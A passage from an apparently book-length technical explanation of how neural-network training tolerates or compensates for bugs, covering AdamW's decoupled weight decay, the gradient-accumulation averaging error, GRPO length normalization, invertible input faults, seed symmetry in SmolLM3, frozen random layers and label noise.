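For years, common libraries combined this penalty with Adam in a way that distorted it even when c was 1. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, to discourage the network from fitting peculiarities of the training examples. In plain gradient descent, multiplying the weights by (1 − λ) at each update produces the same steps as adding a penalty with coefficient λ/γ to the loss. Libraries implemented the penalty and often called it weight decay.

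*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that an L2 penalty and weight decay differ under Adam. The penalty's slope enters m and v along with the slope of the loss, and Adam divides the sum by √v̂. Adam therefore divides the penalty's slope by about 10 for a weight whose loss slopes typically have size 10, and by about 0.1 for a weight whose loss slopes typically have size 0.1. If both weights have the same value, the penalty shrinks the one with small slopes about 100 times as fast, although weight decay is supposed to shrink both equally.

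Their correction, AdamW, keeps the decay out of m and v and subtracts it directly from the weight. It lowered test error by about 15% in relative terms for 26-layer image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and a downsampled version of ImageNet. People had already noticed that Adam produced worse image classifiers than gradient descent with momentum, and suspected the kind of minimum Adam finds or adaptive methods in general. Loshchilov and Hutter concluded that a major factor was the mishandled penalty, a fault in shared code that people had mistaken for a property of the method, as they had with CBOW.

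AdamW also removes the problem with c, because Adam cancels c in the loss part of the update and the decay part never contained it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical decay coefficient for language models. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) reports steadier weights and better models when the coefficient rises and falls with the learning rate.

### Factors that differ between examples

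If each example i has its own wrong factor cᵢ, the program minimizes Σ cᵢℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. Adam cannot cancel these factors because it receives only the summed gradient, not each example's contribution.

Wrong weights on examples matter when the network can't fit all the examples at once. Suppose two blurred photographs look identical to the arrow classifier, but one is labeled "right" and the other "left". If p is the predicted probability of "right", the correct loss is −log p − log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5. If the code counts the right arrow nine times, the loss is −9 log p − log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.9. But if the photographs are sharp, the network can learn both labels, and both losses approach zero whatever the weights are. A network that can fit nearly all its examples will therefore train well even when their weights are badly wrong. The damage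 is greatest on the examples it can't fit, where a developer expects some errors anyway.

### The gradient-accumulation error

An error of this kind in gradient accumulation affected much of the software for training language models until October 2024. When a batch of text needs more memory than a processor has, gradient accumulation splits it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each, adds the gradients and makes one update. The result should be the same as for the whole batch at once.

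The loss of a language model is normally an average over tokens. Suppose one micro-batch has 10 tokens with a total loss of S₁, and another has 90 tokens with a total loss of S₂. The correct loss is (S₁ + S₂)/100, so each token has a weight of 1/100. The faulty code averaged within each micro-batch and then averaged the two results:

½(S₁/10 + S₂/90) = S₁/20 + S₂/180

A token in the short micro-batch now has nine times the weight of a token in the long one. The short micro-batch makes up half of the loss, when it should make up a tenth.

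The reported loss changes too. If the loss per token is 3 in the short micro-batch and 2 in the long one, the correct average is 2.1 and the faulty one is 2.5. Swapping the two losses raises the correct average to 2.9 but leaves the faulty one at 2.5.

Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), by the makers of a program for adapting language models, credits one researcher with finding the problem in 2021 and another with rediscovering it in October 2024. Adding up the gradients at higher precision made no difference, which counted against rounding error, a popular explanation. Unsloth trained with 16 texts per update and split them in five ways, from a single batch of 16 to 16 micro-batches of one text each. The more micro-batches there were, the higher the training loss was. When Unsloth removed the division by the number of tokens, all the loss curves coincided, which identified the division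 as the cause.

Unsloth's proof that the faulty loss is always higher assumes that every text has the same total loss regardless of length. Without that assumption, the faulty loss can be lower, as in the example with 2.9 and 2.5. To see whether the trained model changed, the developers compared LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that are trained while the original model stays fixed. The distance from the full-batch adapter rose from 0.0196 to 0.0286 with more accumulation steps, and they attributed 0.0068 to rounding. These distances confirm that the error altered the weights, but they don't show whether the model got worse.

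A day later, Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) confirmed that the error affected the Trainer in its Transformers library, as well as "many Trainers". The error had been there for some time, and anyone who used one of these Trainers to accumulate gradients over texts of different lengths got the wrong weighting. The fix is to add up the losses from all the micro-batches and divide once by their total number of tokens.

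muellerzr (2024), in *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability*, describes the repair from inside the Transformers team. In a small test, the loss curves with and without accumulation were close before the correction, which helps explain why so few people noticed, and agreed to about five decimal places afterwards. The same error occurs without accumulation when several processors share a batch, because each one averages over its own tokens. An exact correction requires the processors to exchange token counts at every update, which takes time.

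Developers can also avoid the problem by summing the losses without dividing, so that all tokens in a batch count equally. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented language model, traced a performance problem largely to this error and switched to a sum. Summing makes the gradient much larger, but an optimizer such as Adam cancels most of the increase.

The effect on the finished model varies widely. *Finetuning Large Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2024) describes a model that classifies program functions as vulnerable or safe, trained on batches containing varying numbers of functions. Averaging the loss gave a score of 0.57 and summing it gave 0.72, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

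In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) measured a much smaller effect. They found the averaging error in OpenRLHF, Llama-Factory and early versions of verl, three popular training programs. The verl developers corrected it in November 2025, but the other two programs still had it when the paper appeared in April 2026. The team trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times with each version of the OpenRLHF code, using about 46,000 problems with worked solutions.

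| Version of the code | Average score on six tests |
|---|---|
| Both errors present | 48.3 |
| Averaging corrected | 49.1 |
| Optimizer error corrected | 53.4 |
| Both corrected | 54.0 |

Scores varied by up to 0.9 points between runs of the same version, so the 0.8-point difference from correcting the averaging alone could be due to chance. The error made the loss curve more erratic without shifting its general level.

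The optimizer error did far more damage. DeepSpeed, a library that OpenRLHF relies on, has a mode that saves memory by running Adam on the CPU. In that mode, it gave Adam only the gradient of the first micro-batch in each update. Adam can compensate for a gradient that is too small, but not for the loss of the examples in the other micro-batches.

Several research groups had compared new training methods with these weakened models and reported gains. After the corrections, the standard recipe of training on worked solutions and then applying reinforcement learning scored 57.0 on mathematics tests, and the best new method scored 53.2.

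### Length normalization in GRPO

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the problem. In GRPO, a widely used method for training language models to reason, the model writes a group of G answers to each question and the program scores them, typically with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each answer gets an advantage, which is positive if the answer scored above the group's average and negative if it scored below:

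Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

R stands for the scores and std for their standard deviation. Leaving out a clipping step that limits each change, the program maximizes

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ ρᵢₜÂᵢ

where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the probability that the current model gives to token t of that answer, divided by the probability under the model that wrote it. Maximizing this makes the tokens of good answers more likely and those of bad answers less likely.

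*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that dividing by |oᵢ| is wrong if the goal is to maximize the expected score. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-probability of the answer is a sum over tokens. The gradient of the expected score contains the gradient of that whole sum, multiplied by the advantage, with no division by length.

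GRPO divides each answer's advantage by its length in tokens. If two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens each have an advantage of −1, each token of the short answer gets a weight of −0.01 and each token of the long one gets −0.001. Training therefore penalizes the short wrong answer ten times as strongly per token, and the model's wrong answers tend to get longer. Among correct answers, the division favors short ones.

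Dividing by std(R) introduces a factor that differs between questions. The standard deviation is 0.5 if half of 16 answers are correct but 0.24 if only one is, so GRPO gives the second question about twice the relative weight. Very easy questions gain weight in the same way.

The corrected version, Dr. GRPO, drops both divisions and instead divides by a constant, such as the maximum permitted length. Liu and colleagues note that other constants also work and only change the size of the gradient.

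Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. In both cases, answers grew longer as the score rose, but with GRPO they kept growing after the score had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO stopped this and made wrong answers on the tests much shorter, at similar accuracy. Many people had interpreted the growing answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with GRPO, as a sign of developing reasoning. According to Liu and colleagues, the length bias may account for part of that growth.

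They found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older method whose published formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where programs pack text into sequences of equal length, so dividing by the length is dividing by a constant. Limozin and colleagues also trace the averaging error in fine-tuning code to pretraining. In both cases the code was probably correct where programmers first used it.

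Later work mostly accepts the derivation but disagrees about how much the bias matters. *RL in Name Only* (2025) found that training on wrong answers as well as correct ones produces longer outputs. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers were longer than correct ones in one model trained with GRPO's averaging, though hard questions could also explain the difference. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the effect minor in GRPO, because correct and wrong answers have opposite effects, and larger in GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated its experiments with the unbiased version and reached the same conclusions.

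The direction of the bias also depends on the task. The model in *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) lists the objects in an image. Early in training, its shorter lists were more likely to have a positive advantage, so dividing by length amplified their reward and pushed the model toward reporting too few objects.

Other researchers disagree about what should replace the division. Some programs average over all tokens in the group, which weights every token equally. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, blames this rule for rambling answers, because a long answer then contributes more to the total. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, object that if wrong answers are on average twice as long as correct ones, they also get twice the weight on average. They propose averaging over the tokens of correct and wrong answers separately, then combining the two averages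 in proportion to the number of answers of each kind.

Two models were trained on two sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the average percent accuracy on six tests at the end of training.

| Model and training set | Average per answer (GRPO) | Average over all tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5 | 33.6 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
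| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1 | 43.5 | 46.4 |

The balanced rule had the highest final score in three of the four cases, but most of the gaps are small compared with how much scores varied within a run. For example, Qwen3-1.7B trained on DAPO-17k with GRPO's averaging reached 49.5% and then fell to 44.8%.

The correct gradient of the expected score weights all tokens equally, so it also has the extra push from long wrong answers that Huang and colleagues call a bias. Their results therefore concern which rule trains most steadily, and that may not be the mathematically correct one. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise notes that Dr. GRPO reduces bias but makes gradients noisier.

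### A test for a wrong factor

You can check whether a wrong factor is the same for every example and loss term by dividing the weight the code gives each one by the weight it should have. For the forgotten division by 32, this ratio is 32 for every photograph. If there is also a penalty outside the sum, its ratio is 1, so the error has weakened the penalty relative to the photographs' loss. For the two micro-batches, the ratio is 5 for tokens in the short one and 0.56 for tokens in the long one.

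If the results are all equal, and stay equal from step to step, the mistake is equivalent to changing the learning rate. Adam cancels this change, apart from the effects of ε and clipping, and models trained with the code are probably fine. If the results differ, the code has been minimizing a different objective, and changing the learning rate or training longer will not correct that.

A developer can also run the test without reading the code, by computing the gradient for the same examples twice, first as one batch and then as several micro-batches. The two gradients should agree up to rounding. The examples must differ in length, because the faulty averaging gives the correct result when the lengths are equal.

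## Layers that learn to undo faults in the data or the architecture

Some mistakes change what the network computes but not the loss formula. For example, the loading code might swap two color channels, or a layer might get its weights in the wrong order. If the mistake follows a fixed rule, the weights can often adjust to it during training. This adjustment, called compensation, reduces the error's effect on the coded objective even though nobody has fixed the error.

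### Faults that a linear layer can invert

Most layers begin by multiplying their input by a matrix of weights. Let x be the input, a list of numbers, and let W be the weights that the layer would learn from correct data. Suppose a bug always delivers Ax instead of x, where A is some fixed matrix. If A has an inverse, A⁻¹, the layer can use the weights WA⁻¹ instead of W:

(WA⁻¹)(Ax) = Wx

The later layers then receive the same input as they would from correct code. Any loss reachable with correct data is also reachable with the faulty data, and vice versa, so the lowest reachable loss does not change.

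Swapped color channels are the simplest case. Suppose a layer should compute 3 × red − blue, which takes weights of 3 and −1 when red comes first. If the loader puts blue first, the layer learns −1 and 3 instead. Because the starting weights are random, training can reach either pair equally easily.

Another common slip is forgetting to subtract the average pixel values μ from each picture, so that the layer receives x + μ. Layers usually add a learned constant b, called the bias, and a different bias cancels the mistake:

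W(x + μ) + (b − Wμ) = Wx + b

The time training takes to reach the lowest loss may change, even though that loss is the same. Applying weights V to the faulty data is equivalent to applying VA to the correct data. A step of gradient descent changes VA by −γGAᵀA, where γ is the learning rate, G is the gradient with respect to VA, and Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. For swapped channels, AᵀA is the identity matrix, so training proceeds as if the data were correct. If the code forgets to divide the pixel values by 255, AᵀA is about 65,000 times the identity, and plain gradient descent diverges unless someone lowers the learning rate.

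Forgetting to subtract the mean from the inputs slows training. In a layer with one weight, one bias and a squared-error loss, an input with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gives a loss that curves equally in all directions. If the mean is 5 instead, the loss curves 727 times as sharply in one direction as in another. The learning rate has to be small enough for the sharp direction, so progress along the flat one takes hundreds of steps.

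The layer must also be able to represent the weights WA⁻¹. A convolutional layer can compensate for swapped channels because its filters have separate weights for each channel. If the loader shuffles the pixels of every photograph in the same way, A still has an inverse, but a small filter can't combine pixels that were neighbors and are now scattered across the picture.

Language models normally look up a learned vector for each token in a table. In *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table*, Bochkov (2026) replaced the table with each token's number in binary, repeating the 16 bits 64 times to fill the input. Another version first scrambled the bits with a fixed, invertible rule that sets each new bit according to whether certain old bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. In general, no single matrix can undo such a rule, so the rest of the network has to compensate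 for it.

The average perplexity, which is e raised to the loss per token, was 2.36 with plain codes, 2.39 with scrambled codes and 2.44 with the usual table. Runs of the same version differed by almost 5%, so these results are too close to rank. The models with scrambled codes had also trained on about 5% less text. This was a fairly easy test, because it used only one scrambling and the plain token numbers may have had little useful structure to lose.

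### Positions shifted by one

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, need position numbers to represent the order of the text. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, used models that keep a table with one learned vector per position and add that vector to the vector of the token there. If the code starts counting at 2 instead of 1, training puts in row 2 the vector that would have gone in row 1, and every later vector also moves down one row. The loss stays the same as long as the table has a row for the last position.

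Many newer models use rotary embeddings, which make attention depend on the distance between two tokens. Adding one to every position leaves all the distances unchanged, so the model has nothing to compensate for. Shifting the prediction targets is a different kind of mistake, because it changes what the model has to predict or gives it the answer.

### Mirrored pictures with unchanged labels

In Karpathy's example of the forgotten label flip, suppose the augmentation code mirrors a random half of the arrow photographs. No single matrix can undo this fault because it affects only some of the photographs, so the network has to detect which ones the code mirrored.

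According to *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, a network can learn to detect mirrored pictures and reverse its predictions for them. Lettering in a street photograph, for instance, can reveal the flip because it appears backwards. If such cues are always present, the pixels determine the label, and a large enough network can bring the loss close to zero.

Now suppose the photographs show only a symmetrical arrow on a plain background, with as many left arrows as right ones. Half the pictures that appear to show a right arrow are unmirrored and labelled "right", and the other half are mirrored left arrows labelled "left". The network can't tell them apart, so its best prediction is 0.5 for each label. The loss stays at ln 2, or about 0.69, so the developer will probably notice.

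Many real cases lie between these two. If the network can identify the flip with probability q in every picture, its lowest possible loss is −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q). In *Visual Chirality* (2020), Lin, Sun and colleagues measured how well networks detect mirroring by training an image classifier on hundreds of thousands of Instagram photographs of people and testing it on new ones from Instagram and Flickr. The last column of the table applies the formula to an arrow classifier that detects flips equally well.

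| Flip detection | Correct | Lowest loss for the arrow classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No cues | 50% | 0.69 |
| Flickr, resized pictures | 57% | 0.68 |
| Instagram, random crops | 80% | 0.50 |
| Instagram, resized pictures | 92% | 0.28 |
| Perfect cues | 100% | 0 |

A person could find some of the cues, such as text, the buttoned side of a shirt collar or the way someone holds a guitar. Others were invisible traces of image processing. In the resized pictures, the network often relied on the corners, where JPEG compression leaves asymmetric artifacts. Random cropping removed the most obvious of these artifacts and lowered accuracy from 92% to 80%.

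Photographs aren't mirrored in use, so an arrow classifier trained with the mistake answers correctly if it recognizes that they aren't mirrored. But if it relies on traces left by one source of pictures to do so, it may do well on held-out photographs from that source and little better than guessing on photographs from another camera.

*SIGMA* (2026) reports a real case of the mistake. The SIGMA system marks which part of an image someone has edited, using the pictures before and after the edit and the written editing instruction. The training code mirrored both pictures and the correct mask half the time but left the instruction unchanged, so an instruction about the lamp on the left could accompany a picture with that lamp on the right. About 5.7% of the instructions contained words like "left" or "right", so the mismatch affected about 2.9% of the training samples.

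The developers retrained the system without mirroring those samples. Agreement with human-drawn masks, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 77.35 to 78.66 on one collection and from 72.05 to 72.62 on another. Chance differences between runs could explain part of these small gains. The faulty version worked well because few samples were wrong and the system could also find the edit by comparing the two pictures.

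### Data from other examples

The other mistake Karpathy described mixes data from several examples in a batch. A network can learn to ignore what comes from the other examples, and a layer with two weights can show why.

Suppose the layer should predict y from an input x, but a bug gives it a second input z from another example. Its output is wx + vz, and the loss is ½(wx + vz − y)². The slope for v is

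(wx + vz − y)z

The program picks the examples in a batch at random, so z is independent of x and y. If z is also zero on average, the terms with x and y average to zero, and the average slope is v times the average of z². Gradient descent therefore pushes v toward zero. If the average of z² is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, v shrinks by about 10% per step, and after 50 steps about 0.5% of it is left, apart from some noise.

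Later layers can undo a fault only if each example's own data reaches them. If the program reshapes an array instead of swapping its rows and columns, each photograph in a batch of 32 may keep only about a thirty-second of its own numbers. The network can still train well if the right data reaches the later layers by another route, such as a skip connection, which carries a layer's input past that layer.

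Language models can have the same fault. Programs often save computing time by packing several documents into one sequence, with attention blocked between them. Wen and colleagues describe faults that let attention cross these boundaries. Such a fault affects only some documents, so the loss still falls. The model can also learn that text before a boundary does not help predict the text after it.

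*A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* suggests a test for code that mixes information between examples in a batch. The developer sets the loss to the sum of one example's outputs, runs the backward pass to the inputs, and checks that only that example's input has a nonzero gradient.

### Faults in the model itself

Training can also adjust to mistakes in the architecture or in the starting weights. Three cases from language models had very different costs.

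*GPT-NeoX-20B*, an open model with 20 billion weights, has an unintended extra component in every layer. Each layer contains an attention part and a feed-forward part. The input to each passes through layer normalization, which rescales the numbers to a standard range and then applies a learned scale and shift. The developers wanted both parts to share one normalization:

x + Attn(LN₁(x)) + FF(LN₁(x))

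*GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) reports that an oversight in the code gave the feed-forward part its own normalization, LN₂. The developers noticed when training was too far along to restart. In later experiments with small models, the extra normalization made no difference to performance.

This is probably because the linear layer after each normalization can compensate for the difference between them. Both normalizations rescale x in the same way and differ only in their learned scale and shift. The linear layer can absorb a different scale into its weights and a different shift into its bias, so the faulty architecture can compute the same functions as the intended one. The oversight added a few weights and a little computing time.

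Transposing the expert matrices of gpt-oss-20b did far more damage, raising the starting loss from 1.48 to 17.08. A transposed matrix has the same entries and overall strength as the original, so the numbers inside the model can stay in a normal range. But the expert combines its inputs incorrectly. The next layer can't undo this with a single inverse, because each of the 32 experts would need a different one and the model adds their outputs together.

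The loss could still fall and the run could pass its stability checks because the transposed matrices and the weights around them were trainable. Wen and colleagues found the transposition by reading the conversion code and confirmed it by comparing the gradients from one training step with those of a reference implementation.

Compensating is harder here than with swapped channels in a new network, because the fault scrambles weights that have already been through long training. The model has to relearn what the original file contained, usually from a much smaller set of texts. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* mentions a milder mistake: starting from someone else's trained weights without subtracting the mean they used from the inputs. Each output of the first layer is then off by a constant, which a change in the biases can correct.

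Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes the third case, SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights. The model did not fit on one processor, so the program divided each layer between two. Both processors used the same random seed to generate their starting weights, so they drew the same random numbers.

The loss fell smoothly for two days. But after about 1 trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens, the model was scoring worse than the older SmolLM2 had at the same point, although SmolLM2 had only 1.7 billion weights. The team then trained a smaller model twice with the same setup, once with undivided layers and once with divided ones. The divided version had a higher loss and lower test scores. From this, the team traced the problem to the seed, and they fixed it by adding the processor's number to the seed.

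The team restarted the run from the beginning, discarding two days of training on 384 processors, or roughly 18,000 processor-hours. The fault may also have influenced the choice of optimizer. Two alternatives to AdamW had often become unstable in earlier tests at this size, and the team suspects that the seed was the cause but has not confirmed it.

The identical seeds created a symmetry that gradient descent has difficulty breaking. Suppose two hidden units have first weights a₁ and a₂ and second weights d₁ and d₂, so that the output is d₁a₁x + d₂a₂x. The gradient for each unit's first weight is proportional to its second weight, and vice versa. If a₁ = a₂ and d₁ = d₂ at the start, both units receive the same updates and stay identical, so together they can do no more than one unit could.

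A layer whose halves start as exact copies would have the same problem and lose half of its useful width. Hugging Face reports only that the starting weights were correlated and that this slowed convergence, so it is unclear how closely the halves continued to match. But the model performed about as well as SmolLM2 and was levelling off at similar points, as one would expect if nearly half of its weights were redundant. Weights with a lower loss existed, but training was not moving toward them.

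### Networks that stay mostly random

In some experiments, researchers freeze most of a network's weights at random values and train the rest. The frozen weights resemble a large fault that nobody fixes, so these experiments give some idea of how much of a network can be wrong.

Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, trained only the batch normalization parameters of image classifiers. Batch normalization rescales each feature (the output of a filter), then multiplies it by one learned number and adds another. In a 110-layer network, these two numbers per feature made up 0.48% of the weights. The network classified 69.5% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 93.3% when all the weights were trainable and 10% for guessing.

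The network switched off about 27% of its random features. Their learned multipliers ended up within 0.01 of zero, and setting these to exactly zero did not change the accuracy. The choice of which weights to train also mattered. Training two randomly chosen weights per feature instead lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 17 to 21 points across the networks tested.

Zhong and Andreas trained only the layers of small transformers that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, and left the rest at their random initial values. With vectors of 1,024 numbers, these models solved four tasks perfectly, including adding ten-digit numbers and finding an item in a list. With vectors of 16 numbers, they got only 27% of the additions right, while a model of that size with every layer trained got 68%. Training has to find an encoding for which the random layers compute the right answer, and a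 wider network has more such encodings.

More recently, in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) froze the query and key weights, which determine how much each token attends to every other token. This raised the loss on educational web text from 3.05 to 3.16. The model could still learn useful attention patterns because the vectors that enter those weights come from trained layers. When the team replaced attention with a random pattern that did not depend on the text, the loss rose to 4.08, and accuracy in looking up an item in a list fell from 100% to 11%.

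Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, build on a geometric explanation for such results. They train a short list of numbers, which a fixed random map turns into changes to all the weights. Training begins to succeed abruptly once the list passes a certain length, because shorter lists can't reach any weights with a low loss. The required length can be much smaller than the number of weights, because the loss near a good solution is typically sensitive to changes in a few directions and nearly flat in the others. By the same reasoning, a fault that blocks many directions need not stop training if enough directions remain.

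### What compensation costs

Random layers store facts poorly. Zhong and Andreas trained models that used vectors of 128 numbers to memorize arbitrary pairs. The fully trained model learned 80.5% of them, and the one with random inner layers learned 4.5%. The second model had fewer trainable weights, which explains part of the difference, but it also stored less per trainable weight (0.41 bits compared with 2.88). In Dong and colleagues' experiments, freezing the feed-forward layers cut memorization from 100% to 19%.

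*Is the Number of Trainable Parameters All That Actually Matters?* (2021) found a similar limit in language modeling. Models with added frozen random weights followed the same loss curve as models that had only the trainable weights, so the frozen weights neither prevented learning nor contributed to it.

Making the network larger helps, but it requires more weights. Frankle and colleagues trained only the batch normalization parameters and raised the accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 82% by using 866 layers. That network has eight times as many weights as the 110-layer one, which reached 93.3% with ordinary training. The flipped pictures also use up capacity, because the network has to learn to detect mirroring as well as arrows. A fully trained layer, however, can undo a swap of channels without extra weights.

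In some networks the trainable part can't compensate even though the input contains everything it needs. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) describes a frozen, random six-layer transformer that made some progress on copying and addition. On a third task, predicting a cellular automaton (cells that change according to a fixed rule), its training loss stayed at about 0.693 for 50,000 steps. This is ln 2, the same loss as with the undetectable flip, but here the frozen layers were the obstacle.

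### Destroyed information

Adding capacity can't recover information that the fault has removed. If the loader copies the red channel over the blue one, the matrix A has no inverse, and a pure blue arrow looks the same as a black one. This may do little harm if the network only has to tell left from right, since the arrow's shape is still there. But if it has to name the color, the best it can do for blue and black arrows is to predict how often each occurs, as with the undetectable flips.

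### Faults that are absent in use

A network that has learned to undo a fault works correctly only while the fault remains. The layer that learned the weights −1 and 3 for swapped channels gives the right output as long as the channels stay swapped. If an app delivers the channels in the correct order, a pixel with a red value of 1 and a blue value of 0 produces −1 instead of 3. An arrow classifier trained with every picture mirrored and no label changed would get nearly every unmirrored arrow wrong.

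Held-out data often passes through the same loading code as the training data, so testing on it can't reveal this problem. The same is true of the position shift. If the training code counts from 2 but the code that runs the finished model counts from 1, the first token gets a position vector that was never trained, and every other token gets the vector meant for the token before it.

Language models are prone to such mismatches because training and use often rely on separate programs. Wen and colleagues found 12 problems in which the training code formatted, split or masked conversations differently from the model's official release, and 11 of them were silent. A model can learn an incorrect format about as easily as the official one, but it will receive users' conversations in the official format.

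Developers can also create the mismatch by correcting the loading code after training. The model trained on swapped channels then receives channels in the correct order, and its accuracy drops. The developers have to retrain it, reorder its first-layer weights to match, or keep the swap for as long as they use that model.

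## Wrong labels and wrong rewards

A network can learn to undo a fault that follows a fixed rule, but not the random mistakes of an annotator who sometimes clicks the wrong button. Training can still succeed because these mistakes push the network's weights in many different directions, so their effects largely cancel when the program averages over thousands of examples.

### Why random label errors average out

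Suppose a classifier has K classes and a share e of its training labels is wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes. Among pictures of one class, the true label then has a frequency of 1 − e and each wrong label a frequency of e/(K − 1). The true label is the most frequent one as long as

e < (K − 1)/K

This limit is 50% for the arrow classifier, which has two classes, and 90% for a classifier with ten.

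With ten classes and 80% wrong labels, the true class keeps 20% of the labels and each other class gets about 8.9%. If nothing in a picture reveals whether its label is wrong, the best a network can do on new pictures is to predict these frequencies. Its average loss is then

−0.2 log 0.2 − 0.8 log 0.089 = 2.26

Guessing evenly over ten classes gives a loss of 2.30. Perfect training therefore lowers the loss by only 2%, even though the trained network always gives the right class the highest probability. Someone who watched only the loss would conclude that the network had learned almost nothing.

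The errors cancel in the average gradient. A classifier computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to a class's score is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if the label is that class. At the start of training every probability is about 0.1, so with correct labels the slope is −0.9 for the true class and 0.1 for each of the others. Averaged over the noisy labels, the slopes are −0.1 and 0.011. Both are a ninth of the correct values, so the average update starts out in the right direction but is too short.

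The gradient from a single batch differs from the average, however, and wrong labels make that difference matter more. They make the useful part of the gradient nine times smaller, while the random part shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples. By this rough count, the program needs about 81 times as many examples to get the same ratio of signal to noise.

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added up to 100 randomly labeled pictures to the training set for each correctly labeled one. At 100 to 1, about 11 labels in 101 were right, compared with 10.1 expected by chance. A four-layer convolutional network still classified 91% of handwritten digits correctly on a clean test set, while a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, got 40% right. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer network reached 85% with ten random labels for each correct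 one.

The network needed 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy on the digits when there were 10 random labels for every correct one, and 10,000 when there were 50. That is a factor of 5, close to the 4.6 predicted by the rough count above. Larger batches also helped, as expected if the errors cancel within a batch.

These results understate the harm from ordinary labeling mistakes for two reasons. Rolnick and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each noise level, and low rates worked best when noise was high. They also kept the number of correct labels fixed, whereas a careless annotator replaces correct labels with wrong ones. In their tests, losing correct labels did more harm than adding wrong ones.

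However, a large network trained for long enough on a small dataset can memorize each wrong label. The training loss then falls far below 2.26, and accuracy on new pictures usually gets worse.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Real labeling errors are rarely spread evenly across the wrong classes, so Rolnick and colleagues made some wrong labels more common than others, using 20 random labels for each correct one. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one.

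That gap has to exist for every kind of picture the network can tell apart. Suppose one arrow label in ten is wrong. If the annotators made these mistakes at random, the correct label is still the most common one for every kind of arrow. But if they mislabeled every curved arrow and no others, the network learns the wrong label for curved arrows. The table shows the accuracy of a network that has learned as well as its labels allow.

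| Wrong labels | Accuracy on held-out photographs with the same kind of labels | Accuracy against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| A random tenth | 90% | 100% |
| All curved arrows, a tenth of the total | 100% | 90% |

The dataset that produces the worse network gets the higher held-out score. A developer whose labels contain the curved-arrow mistake sees a perfect result, while one whose labels contain random slips sees a network that seems to fail on one photograph in ten. Only a test set with carefully checked labels would show which network is better.

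### A network trained only on another model's mistakes

A network can even learn some correct answers from wrong labels if the errors follow a pattern. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) started with an 18-layer classifier that had trained only briefly on CIFAR-10 and got 63.1% of the test pictures right. Wallace used it to relabel all 50,000 training pictures, then removed every picture it had labeled correctly, which left 18,768 pictures with wrong labels. A second network, trained from scratch on these alone, got 49.7% of the original test set right, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

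The counting argument can't explain this, because the true label never appears in the data. If the errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the network would have learned to give the true class the lowest probability.

Wallace's explanation is that the wrong labels carry information about the model that produced them. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and here it worked with only the wrong outputs. Ilyas and colleagues, whose paper Wallace was commenting on, partly accepted this explanation and gave an example. A half-trained network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse in a meadow "frog". A new network trained on that wrong label learns to associate green with frogs, which helps it recognize real frogs.

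In another version, Wallace had a digit classifier label pictures of clothes, so a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained on these pictures and labels correctly classified 91% of handwritten digits, although its training data contained no handwritten digits.

A programming error could easily produce Wallace's dataset. Developers often have a model label new data, then filter out its mistakes. If the filter's condition is inverted, it keeps only the mistakes. The resulting classifier would be right about half the time, so the bug would look like a weak model.

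### Rewards for checkable problems

Much recent work on reasoning uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program can check the answers to the problems, mostly in mathematics. The program compares each final answer with a stored one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. GRPO or a similar algorithm then trains the model on these rewards.

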